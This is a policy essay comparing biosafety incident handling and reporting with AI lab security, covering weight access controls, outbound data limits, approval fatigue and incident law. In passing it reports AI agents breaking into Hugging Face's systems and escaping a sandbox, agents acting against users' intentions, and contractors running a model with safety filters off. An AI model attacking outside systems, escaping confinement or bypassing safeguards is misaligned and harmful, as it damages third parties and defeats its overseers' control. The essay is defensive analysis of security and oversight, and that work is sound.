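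Le Duc and colleagues concede that this decision is subjective and offer no trial showing that the method prevents accidents. The method improves on a course by denying access to anyone who cannot do the task. An AI lab could do the same for the few dozen people who handle model weights. A trainee would request access to a dummy file, move it to an approved machine, delete the old copy and respond to a false alarm, while an experienced colleague watched. Anyone who failed would practice and try again before handling the real weights. The lab should repeat the test when it changes its systems, since people who learned the old procedure may keep following it.

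### Making the safe action the default

Even skilled people get distracted. In an observational study of 93 workers in 21 BSL-2 laboratories, 72% touched their faces, which can transfer an infection from the hand to the nose or mouth. Workers who thought an infection would be severe touched their faces a little less often, but a face shield blocks the hand regardless of what the worker believes.

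Many protections in biology laboratories don't depend on workers remembering to act. A biosafety cabinet draws air inward, away from the worker, and filters it before releasing it. Interlocked doors at the entrance to a containment laboratory will not open at the same time, so nobody has to remember to close the first. *Incident reporting and biosafety training in a BSL-3 select agent facility* examined three years of reports and found that most incidents had very small consequences and happened inside a cabinet, where the equipment could contain them. Workers can still weaken a cabinet's protection, for example by blocking its air intake with a notebook.

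Safety rules that apply regardless of the task can lose support. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* records that American and European scientists strongly opposed a rule requiring two people in the laboratory at all times. Yet most BSL-4 procedures for handling animals already require two people, according to Le Duc and colleagues. Similarly, an AI lab can require a second person only for specific dangerous actions, such as copying model weights.

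Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest public account of such controls at an AI company. To access model weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs another person's approval. The permission also expires automatically.

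The physical key also protects against phishing better than training does. Modern keys check the address of the login page and don't respond to a fake one, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. An attacker might still persuade someone to install malicious software, which is one reason company devices at Anthropic run only approved programs. The company also requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and digital signatures that show who made them.

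OpenAI has described similar protections for unreleased weights, including approval by several people and limits on outbound traffic, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. To discourage excessive access, it has also suggested specific roles by default. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* explains that employees could search for the resource they needed, and GPT-4 would suggest a role that granted access to it. Without such help, busy engineers tend to request a broad role they know will work.

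These accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither has published a trial of its controls. But controls are easier to test than habits. A lab can have its own staff try to copy a dummy model without permission.

### How long a thief would need

Anthropic considers its limits on outbound data its most unusual control. The limits cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are so large, this hinders a thief much more than a researcher.

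Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes. Copying them takes about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second and about 230 days at 100 kilobytes a second. The table assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance without a pause and that nobody notices. The last column also assumes that the thief first shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, which makes the model somewhat worse.

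| Limit on all outbound data | Full copy | Copy shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days |

The limit gives analysts time to notice a theft. If they review outbound traffic once a week, a thief copying at the highest rate will have finished before they look. At the lowest rate, the thief will have 3% of the full file after a week, and a small fraction of a model's weights is of little use on its own.

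The limit has to cover the outbound data from all machines combined. If each of 100 machines may send 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who controls them all can send 10 megabytes a second and copy out the full weights in 2.3 days. The model's answers to customers are outbound data too. Ten thousand answers in progress, each at 200 bytes a second, add up to 2 megabytes a second, enough to send out the full weights in under 12 days. The lab therefore needs a separate route for answers, with checks that it carries only answers. No practical limit protects small secrets, such as a description of a training method.

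Anthropic calls its own limits on outbound data preliminary and does not publish the rate. It expects to lower them until a thief who had broken into most of its systems would still struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. To set the limits, its engineers already had to find out how data was leaving the company.

### How controls decay in a research lab

Research changes constantly, so people keep finding good reasons to bypass a control. A team might get a two-week exemption from the outbound limit to send a large dataset to a partner. The project runs late, the engineer who requested the exemption changes teams, and the route stays open. If it allows 10 megabytes a second and can reach the weights, an attacker could copy them out in 2.3 days, whatever the official limit. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining tasks, along with better tracking of whether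 staff resolved them on time, but it did not say how many there were.

A lab can track how many exceptions to security controls are open, their median age, and how many have passed their end date or been renewed more than once. Each exception should expire automatically, as access to the model weights does. If half the teams need the same exception, the control does not fit the work, and the security team should redesign it before researchers work around it.

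Approval checks weaken less visibly, because the records show two names beside every access whether or not the approver read the request. An approver who sees 40 legitimate requests a day soon stops reading them, much as employees in the phishing trial closed the training page. If she approves 95% of bad requests, a thief with one stolen account will usually get access on the first attempt.

Warning signs include approvals within a few seconds, approvers who never refuse, and pairs of colleagues who always approve each other's requests. None is conclusive, because an approver may already know about the request. The lab should therefore occasionally plant a false request with a reason that makes no sense. Even an approver who catches all of 20 planted requests could plausibly miss as many as 14% of bad ones, so the lab should combine results across approvers. Reducing the number of requests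 would probably help more than urging people to concentrate. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, which leaves people more time for the sensitive ones. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but a thief who finds something it misses can use the same trick repeatedly.

Shared credentials undermine both activity logs and second-person approval. Researchers running a long training job may share one account so that whoever is awake can restart it. Five people's actions then appear in the logs under one name, and someone who can use two accounts can approve their own request. The lab can look for accounts active in two places at once, logins while the owner is on vacation, and keys that still work after their project has ended. It also has to give the team a legitimate way to restart the job at night, or the sharing will resume. No leading AI lab appears to have published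 figures on how often staff share credentials or approve requests without reading them.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic recently exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that lets software use a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, Mythos Preview was available this way without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks.

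## Getting incidents reported and investigated

Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were misusing its models. A lab can find such problems sooner if its own staff and contractors report them, including the ones they caused. But a person who reports her own mistake risks punishment, and her report may give a regulator a reason to investigate her employer.

The CDC had this problem in 2014, although it helps enforce the select agent rules and write the safety manual that American biology laboratories use.

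### Anthrax and bird flu at CDC

On June 5, 2014, a scientist in CDC's bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight select agents, including anthrax, to test a faster way of identifying them. According to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, the scientist treated the bacteria with a chemical for 10 minutes, then put some of the material on plates to see whether anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so staff moved the remaining material, which had sat in the chemical all that time, from a BSL-3 laboratory to BSL-2 laboratories with fewer protections. On June 13, a colleague noticed growth on the anthrax plate, which meant the material they had moved might also have contained live bacteria.

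CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, then concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Nobody fell ill. Later experiments suggested the risk had been very small, although the chemical did not kill every spore in a concentrated sample.

CDC's inquiry blamed the incident mainly on the lack of a written plan that senior scientists had reviewed and approved. It also found that staff had:

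- used an unapproved sterilization method
- moved the samples without confirming that the bacteria were dead
- chosen a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done
- known too little of the published research, which showed that killing anthrax took extra steps
- worked without a standard procedure for killing and moving select agents

CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, also told Congress that the agency had struggled to work out who might have been exposed, had no single leader for the response at first, and had told most employees little (Frieden, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*). An AI lab that finds its weights on an unapproved server will likewise need to know who could have copied them and who is in charge of the response.

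The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other labs in 2006. Frieden conceded that CDC had corrected past incidents one at a time without addressing the wider pattern.

Early in 2014, CDC's influenza laboratory had also contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. Scientists there discovered the contamination in May and told the influenza laboratory, but Frieden did not hear about it until July. The virus had stayed in high-containment laboratories throughout. That August, CDC (2014) concluded that a scientist had probably departed from good practice, and that the team had no approved protocol for the work. Staff reported the incident late partly because they did not understand which select agent incidents they had to report, a problem that removing the fear of punishment would not have fixed.

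### What CDC's staff feared

In July 2014 CDC asked 11 outside experts to review its laboratory safety. They visited laboratories, surveyed staff and interviewed managers. The chair was Kenneth Berns, who had also served on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers.

A panel that reviewed lab safety at CDC found that a significant percentage of staff feared repercussions, for themselves or the agency, if they reported an exposure, according to CIDRAP's *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*. Staff who worked at BSL-3 and BSL-4 gave the most negative answers about how CDC's leaders responded to accidents. The panel also wrote that many staff viewed safety as "separate from and outside the primary missions" of research and public health.

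During the anthrax incident, many scientists worried that they had broken select agent rules, but the panel found no mention of similar worry about biosafety. In Scientific American's *Why the CDC Was Blasted over Lab Safety Violations*, panel co-chair Joseph Kanabrocki summarized the staff's attitude as "we don't want to get the agency in trouble". Berns added that people feared a complaint could shut down their laboratory and affect everyone in it.

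Recent events gave them reason to think so. Frieden had closed the anthrax laboratory three days after the discovery, and in July he stopped biological material from leaving any of CDC's BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories. Both were sensible precautions, but they also showed technicians elsewhere that one report could halt their colleagues' work. In his testimony, Frieden promised "appropriate personnel action" against people who had contributed to the incidents or failed to report them. He also said that he wanted a culture of openness and that future reports could be a sign of improvement. A technician who had made an honest mistake could not tell which of these statements applied to her.

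This is a warning for AI labs, because select agent rules are largely security rules. If penalties for security violations are severe, an engineer who finds a copy of the weights in the wrong place may ask whether she has broken a rule before she asks whether someone has stolen them.

### A year of reforms

The panel recommended that staff be able to report incidents promptly without fear of punishment, and that CDC treat failure to report as a breach of responsibility. CDC created a senior laboratory safety post that reported to the director. It also revised its reporting procedures, searched about 1,000 rooms for misplaced select agents, and began rewarding employees who improved safety.

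The panel returned in 2015 and credited CDC with some progress, according to Government Executive's *CDC Makes Modest Progress in Improving Lab Safety*. But it called the response to a second staff survey "disappointingly low". Some staff, especially contractors, still feared retribution. Others said that much of CDC's reaction had been to add paperwork, and that signing a form did not necessarily improve the culture.

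CDC had earlier cited positive comments from laboratory scientists. Those comments may have been sincere, but the survey drew too few responses to show that the fear had declined.

### How many accidents go unreported

Manheim, in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, asked biosafety officers why laboratory workers might not report accidents. Sixty responded, mostly in the United States. Of these, 49 agreed that workers understood that reporting protected their own safety, and 49 agreed that workers also had reasons not to report. The second group gave these reasons:

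| Reason not to report | Officers who chose it, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 29 |
| Loss of a job | 25 |
| Reporting is complicated or difficult | 25 |
| Social pressure | 24 |

A lab can make reporting easier within a week, but persuading people that they won't lose their jobs may take years. One officer wrote that reports increased after the institution stopped punishing people for accidents, but that people still feared losing their jobs.

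The survey is limited because the officers were describing other people's motives and because the response rate was low, at about 9% by Manheim's estimate. Officers at the laxest laboratories were probably the least likely to reply.

One officer guessed that workers reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving the most dangerous pathogens, such as select agents. This contrasts with CDC's experience and suggests that legal duties can increase reporting of the incidents they cover, even if they make staff anxious.

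In a Brazilian study, *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, workers described 29 accidents in questionnaires, and 13 of them (45%) did not appear in the official records. The share of unreported incidents could be higher at an AI lab, because an injured worker has a medical reason to come forward, while an engineer who briefly exposed a restricted file may have no comparable reason.

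### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University contracted brucellosis after cleaning a chamber in which researchers exposed animals to airborne *Brucella*, a select agent. Federal rules required the university to report the infection to CDC. It did so only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored biodefense research, asked for the university's records. The group then found that the university had also not reported that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

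The CDC suspended all of the university's select agent research in mid-2007, and its inspectors found many more violations. The university paid $1 million in 2008 to settle the case. *Biosafety accidents on the rise* (Katsnelson, 2007) cites an Associated Press count of more than 100 incidents at American biosafety laboratories since 2003, some of which the laboratories had not reported as required.

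Other universities could conclude from the case that hiding an infection leads to a heavy penalty, or that any contact with CDC may bring inspectors who find other problems and stop unrelated research. Regulators can encourage the first conclusion by stating how much of a penalty is for the concealment and by letting unaffected laboratories keep working.

### Forgiving mistakes and punishing concealment

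Suppose an engineer copies a restricted file to her own laptop, realizes her mistake and deletes it. She thinks the lab has a 10% chance of finding out. If it does, she will lose her job, which she values at a year's pay. Her expected loss from staying silent is a tenth of that, or about five weeks' pay. If reporting the mistake would cost her a promotion worth more than that, she expects to lose less by staying silent.

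Few people make this calculation explicitly, but it shows why threats alone work badly when a lab rarely detects lapses. If better logs raised the chance of discovery to 50%, her expected loss from staying silent would be six months' pay. The lab can also ensure that she loses almost nothing by reporting, which is usually quicker than improving the logs.

A lab can encourage reporting without tolerating concealment by promising not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly, and dismissing people who hide them. American aviation works roughly this way. Pilots can report to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes names before publishing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

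Biologists have wanted something similar for years. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (2017) called for a national database of incidents and near misses, but noted that many institutions were reluctant to share this information. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) noted that select agent laboratories still had no anonymous, voluntary system for reporting incidents.

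In security, a thief who expects to be caught can report the theft as a mistake, a problem that rarely arises with pilots. The promise made to people who report incidents should therefore limit punishment but not investigation, as Linwei Ding's assurances to Google illustrate. Engineers should know beforehand that if they report a copied file, the security team will check their logs that day as a matter of routine.

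The promise should also cover the reporter's colleagues. If her team loses two days of computing time while investigators examine a server, the lab can give the time back. Otherwise her teammates will have the same reason to discourage reporting as the CDC scientists who feared a shutdown.

Executives should also expect more reports. Suppose staff cause 100 lapses in one year and report 20, then cause 60 the next year and report 45. Reports have more than doubled, although lapses have fallen by 40%. If the lab pays bonuses to team leads with few reported incidents, it will reward underreporting.

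### Two incidents at OpenAI

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

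OpenAI may have been right about the intruder. But for 15 months, outsiders could not question that judgment, and other labs with similar forums got no public warning. The company also treated stolen research as less important to disclose than stolen customer data, although the research may matter more to a rival state.

OpenAI was more forthcoming after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, though only under pressure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive called for openness, according to the headline of ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its work with outside advisers, and that it would publish a technical report once the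 review was complete.

#### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let two research organizations investigate the attack on Hugging Face. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and the other was Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that their findings came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. That was about six weeks after the attack. CDC's outside panel took roughly six months to finish its report, and CDC took another two months to post it.

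The investigation was fast, but its scope was narrow. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess its safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

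METR had described a fuller investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower early investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. The August report fits that suggestion if someone completes the rest of the investigation.

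METR is only partly independent. It published findings that were uncomfortable for OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But it has worked with OpenAI on other projects, relies on AI companies for access to their models, and cannot compel them to answer questions. OpenAI decided whether to let investigators in and what they could examine.

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's management came from the company's own report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but readers had to trust its account of its own failures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the outside researchers' work but pointed out that it barely discussed organizational failures.

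Legal exposure can make a company cautious about investigating an incident. OpenAI had a plausible reason to limit the investigation, because a thorough account of what managers knew could help anyone suing the company. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's attorney general announced an investigation and that the state sued in November.

At CDC, the internal inquiry identified missing plans and poor procedures. Only an outside panel, which had permission to survey the staff, documented their fear of reporting. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* says that a search for root causes should consider whether senior decision-makers ignored workers' concerns or made workers afraid to report. An internal investigator who answers to those decision-makers is in a poor position to find out whether they did.

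An AI lab should agree on terms with an outside investigator before it has an incident. The agreement could require the investigation to cover events from the first warning sign onward, guarantee private interviews with staff, and set a publication date. The lab could ask the investigator to remove technical details that would help an intruder, but not conclusions about its managers.

### What AI companies must report

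California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines for the first report.

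| Rule | Incidents it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after someone tampers with or steals weights, or after a developer loses control of a model; some dangerous deception by a model outside testing | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
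| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53 lets developers send 24-hour reports to whichever authority suits the incident, including the police, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, the law firm O'Melveny notes.

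If a spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Select agent rules require a laboratory to report a theft or loss immediately, even if nobody has fallen ill. The same rule would be better for weights, because the harm may come years later and in another country, when a report would be too late to be useful.

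The attack on Hugging Face was not reportable either. A state official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. SB 53 covers few incidents without death, injury or catastrophic harm, and its provision on deceptive models excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, as KQED explains in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

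That month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal covered conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. It would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights or a repeat of the 2023 intrusion.

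Employees can also report some dangers to the state. But late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Contractors at the CDC were especially afraid of retribution, so an AI lab should protect everyone who works on its systems, including contractors, even if the law doesn't require it.

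### What to publish and when

Security staff have a good argument against publishing incidents, since a detailed account could help the next thief. A flaw the lab has fixed may still exist at its competitors.

California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Officials may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report those they had.

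Anonymity will also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a handful of companies train leading models, so readers could often guess which one a summary described. Biology has a similar problem. None of Manheim's respondents reported having a BSL-4 laboratory, and he suspects that some left the question blank because these laboratories are so rare that answering could identify them. If the state removes enough detail to hide the company, other labs may have little left to learn from.

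Delaying publication is a better protection, because many technical details become less useful to attackers once labs have fixed the flaw. METR did this in 2026 after attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. It described both incidents and its response at the end of August. In May, it had published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it private information. Companies can therefore share secrets with an outsider who later publishes the lessons, though all four took part voluntarily.

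Confidentiality needs an end date, or companies will withhold embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. A lab should also disclose that an incident happened separately from how it happened. In 2023, OpenAI could have told the public that someone had stolen research discussions, and privately told other labs how, since they needed to know.

The hypothetical 400-person lab might adopt this timetable for a serious incident, unless the law requires something faster.

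| Time after discovery | Who learns about it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Security staff on call | A few lines from whoever noticed the problem |
| 1 day | The chief executive, a board member and the outside investigator | What is at risk and who is in charge |
| 5 days | Regulators, and other labs that may have the same flaw | How to check for the flaw and fix it |
| 30 days | All employees | What happened, and what the lab has changed |
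| 90 days | The public | What the intruder took, how long it went unnoticed, and the causes, including decisions by managers |

When a flaw takes longer than 90 days to fix, the lab could withhold the technical cause and publish the rest. The outside investigator should decide whether a detail is still dangerous to publish, because managers who ignored a warning may find it easy to believe that the warning must stay secret for security reasons.

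## Meeting government security rules: what universities did and what it cost

Governments tell research organizations how to protect their work before anything goes wrong, as well as how to report incidents afterward. American universities have much more experience with the protective rules than AI labs do. Penn State's *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026) reports that Andrew Read, the university's senior vice president for research, told more than 600 colleagues in July 2026 that federal research security rules and policies had increased by 172% in ten years.

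Universities appointed officials, built secure computer systems and signed certificates. It is much less clear that their research became harder to steal, and the government has accused two of them of reporting protections they did not have.

### Open unless classified

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology. According to Physics Today, they used export controls and a change to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, and several scientific societies protested. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that a good deal of technology reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication.

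The Reagan administration settled the dispute with a directive, NSDD-189, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency funding the work must classify it, and must consider doing so before awarding the grant.

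A professor could therefore publish freely from any federal project that was not classified. But agencies could still review research in progress and classify it later, which Physics Today called a loophole. They also kept creating restrictions short of classification, and these multiplied after the attacks of September 2001. In 2008 the Defense Department ordered its agencies to stop imposing such restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, as FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes. FAS noted that a later memo repeated the order in nearly identical words. The repetition suggests that not everyone had obeyed the first memo.

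AI companies cannot claim the protection of NSDD-189, which applies to federally funded work and excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily restrict. When a researcher moves from a university to an AI lab that withholds her results, the directive no longer protects her work, though she may feel that she is doing the same fundamental research as before.

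### The rules since 2021

NSDD-189 remains in force, but newer rules regulate the people and computers around open research instead of its results.

| Rule | What it asks of universities | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021 | Disclosure of outside support; a research security program if the university receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money | Agencies use common disclosure forms; in February universities were still waiting for them to require certified programs |
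| CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Security training; yearly reports to the National Science Foundation (NSF) of support worth $50,000 or more from countries of concern; no part in foreign recruitment programs that the US considers harmful | Training rules due to apply at five agencies by August |
| NIST SP 800-171 | 110 security requirements for sensitive but unclassified government information | The Defense Department enforces the second revision |
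| CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification | Proof that a defense contractor meets the required standard | Self-assessment continues; the Pentagon suspended mandatory outside certification in July |

The research security programs have four parts: cybersecurity, protection for people traveling abroad, training, and compliance with export controls. The White House science office set out the details three and a half years after the memorandum and asked agencies to preserve openness and avoid encouraging xenophobia (OSTP, 2024). Agencies had six months to write plans and up to six more to put their policies into effect, and universities then had up to 18 months to comply. Even if every agency had kept to this timetable, some universities could have had until January 2027, six years after the president signed the memorandum.

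Agencies did not keep to the schedule. The cybersecurity standards and the travel training were still pending in September 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a summary by AAU, an association of leading universities, reported that the final guidelines for both were still missing in February. Each agency also sets its own start date. *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, a guide by the law firm BakerHostetler, warns that a university may face several deadlines for one program and recommends putting one person in charge of tracking them.

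Training advanced faster because the NSF paid for a shared course that all five agencies accept. Researchers confirm on their applications that they have taken the course in the past year. According to Lehigh University, for NIH grants a university official then signs the front page to certify that everyone listed has taken it. Both statements can be true even if no one has learned to recognize an approach from a foreign intelligence service.

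The agencies that impose these requirements do not always share information about research security risks with each other. In June 2026, GAO (2026), which audits the government for Congress, still listed this as a problem needing urgent attention. A university can report a suspicious foreign contract to one agency, and another agency that funds the same laboratory may never hear about it.

### Grading one's own security

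Universities that do defense work face stricter rules. If they handle controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government requires them to protect, they must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. These range from limiting who can log in to recording what each user does.

The Defense Department asks contractors to score themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, depending on importance, so the score can fall as low as −203. An official who sees only a total of 98 can't tell whether the contractor has twelve small gaps or two serious gaps and two small ones.

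Starting November 10, 2026, Phase 2 of CMMC would have required many contractors to get certified by an outside assessor. In July the Pentagon suspended that phase and ordered a 60-day review, but kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Government research had suggested that the requirement would drive many companies out of defense work (SC Media, 2026, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*). Contractors still had to protect the information, and executives who spoke to Alspach (2026, *CMMC*) warned them not to assume the program had ended.

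*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes how an association of university technology staff also asked for more flexible requirements and more help from the department's experts. Both requests are reasonable for institutions whose laboratories run unusual equipment. But the suspension removed the outside check and left self-assessment, which had failed in the two best-known university cases.

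### Penn State and Georgia Tech

The False Claims Act allows the government to recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

In October 2024 Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it violated security requirements in 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The Justice Department alleged that between 2018 and 2023 the university had not put required protections in place or properly carried out its plans to add them. It also alleged that Penn State misstated when it would close known gaps and used an outside cloud service that did not meet the requirements. The case began with a lawsuit by the former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory, who received $250,000.

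Georgia Tech's contracting arm paid $875,000 in September 2025 to settle a case brought by two former members of the university's security team. According to the government, a laboratory that did cybersecurity research for the military ran no antivirus software on its computers until December 2021 because the professor in charge objected. The university had also reported a score of 98 for its entire campus, although it had no campus-wide system to score. The government's complaint said that colleagues compared researchers who won large contracts to star quarterbacks, and that security staff could not easily overrule them.

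Neither university admitted liability. Georgia Tech said that nobody had stolen any information and that the government had told it the research needed no such restrictions. The settlement did not resolve these claims. If the government did tell Georgia Tech this, its staff may have believed they were doing open research of the kind NSDD-189 protects, even though the university's contracts promised security.

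The payments were small. Penn State paid $1.25 million, roughly 0.1% of the more than $1 billion it spends on research each year. The risk that security staff will sue a university that ignores them may matter more, because they know which reports are false and the law protects them from retaliation.

### Enclaves, central offices and lost partners

Penn State now has a central research security program, export control specialists and LionSHIELD, a closed computer system for controlled information. Such a system, usually called an enclave, lets a university apply the 110 requirements to a limited set of machines and people instead of the whole campus.

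The enclave is a weak way to change culture, because a professor who works in it on Tuesdays may spend the rest of the week sharing everything. It also can't protect a file's contents once someone describes them in an email. The approach suits organizations whose sensitive work is small and separable from the rest. At an AI lab, that description fits the weights better than the training code or research ideas.

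The central office mostly gives advice. Read told faculty that they didn't need to become experts in federal rules and should ask early if unsure. Staff who plan to take university data or software abroad should request a review at least three weeks before they leave. He also warned that old relationships can cause trouble, for example when a former graduate student takes a job at a foreign institution that the government later restricts. Researchers can't prevent this by following current rules, which is a good reason to have an office that tracks changes to them.

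Some universities avoid restrictions by turning down the work. Stanford has had a policy since 1969 against research it can't publish openly, with limited exceptions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead does its classified research at a separate site, Lincoln Laboratory. Universities rarely publish how many contracts they decline, so it is unknown how much expertise the government loses. An AI lab can't turn down work on its most sensitive asset, the model, because its business depends on it.

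Universities also end foreign partnerships. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. In October the department said that all 30 had cut ties with institutions it considers a concern, and that they had taken more than 80 steps to do so. The order clearly changed what universities did, but the count does not show whether any of the partnerships had leaked research or how many harmless ones administrators ended to be safe.

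More restrictions may follow. In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget proposed broad changes to federal grant rules, one of three recent proposals that *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026) describes. Read said these changes would require federal approval for nearly every element of a research project and slow low-risk collaborations along with dangerous ones. The White House cannot make the rule final before mid-December, according to *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026).

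### Published estimates of the cost

COGR estimated in 2022 that the new disclosure rules alone would cost research institutions more than $50 million in their first year. The Defense Department calculated in 2024 that outside CMMC certification at the level covering controlled unclassified information would cost a larger organization about $118,000 every three years. SC Media gives an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses to comply.

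These figures measure different things and come from organizations with a stake in them. COGR represents the universities that pay. The department's figure leaves out the cost of the security measures, on the grounds that contractors should already have had them. For a university that has to build an enclave from nothing, those measures are likely to cost far more than the assessor's fee.

None of the estimates includes research that never happened, which may be the largest loss and is the hardest to measure. Biology has had one serious attempt to measure it.

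### Fewer papers for each dollar

In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of what happened to American research on anthrax and Ebola after the select agent laws of 2001 and 2002. They counted papers from before and after the laws, excluding reviews and other work the laws would not affect, and compared the totals with funding recorded in two databases. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not a select agent.

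Morse gives the results in papers per million dollars. The last column is simple division.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

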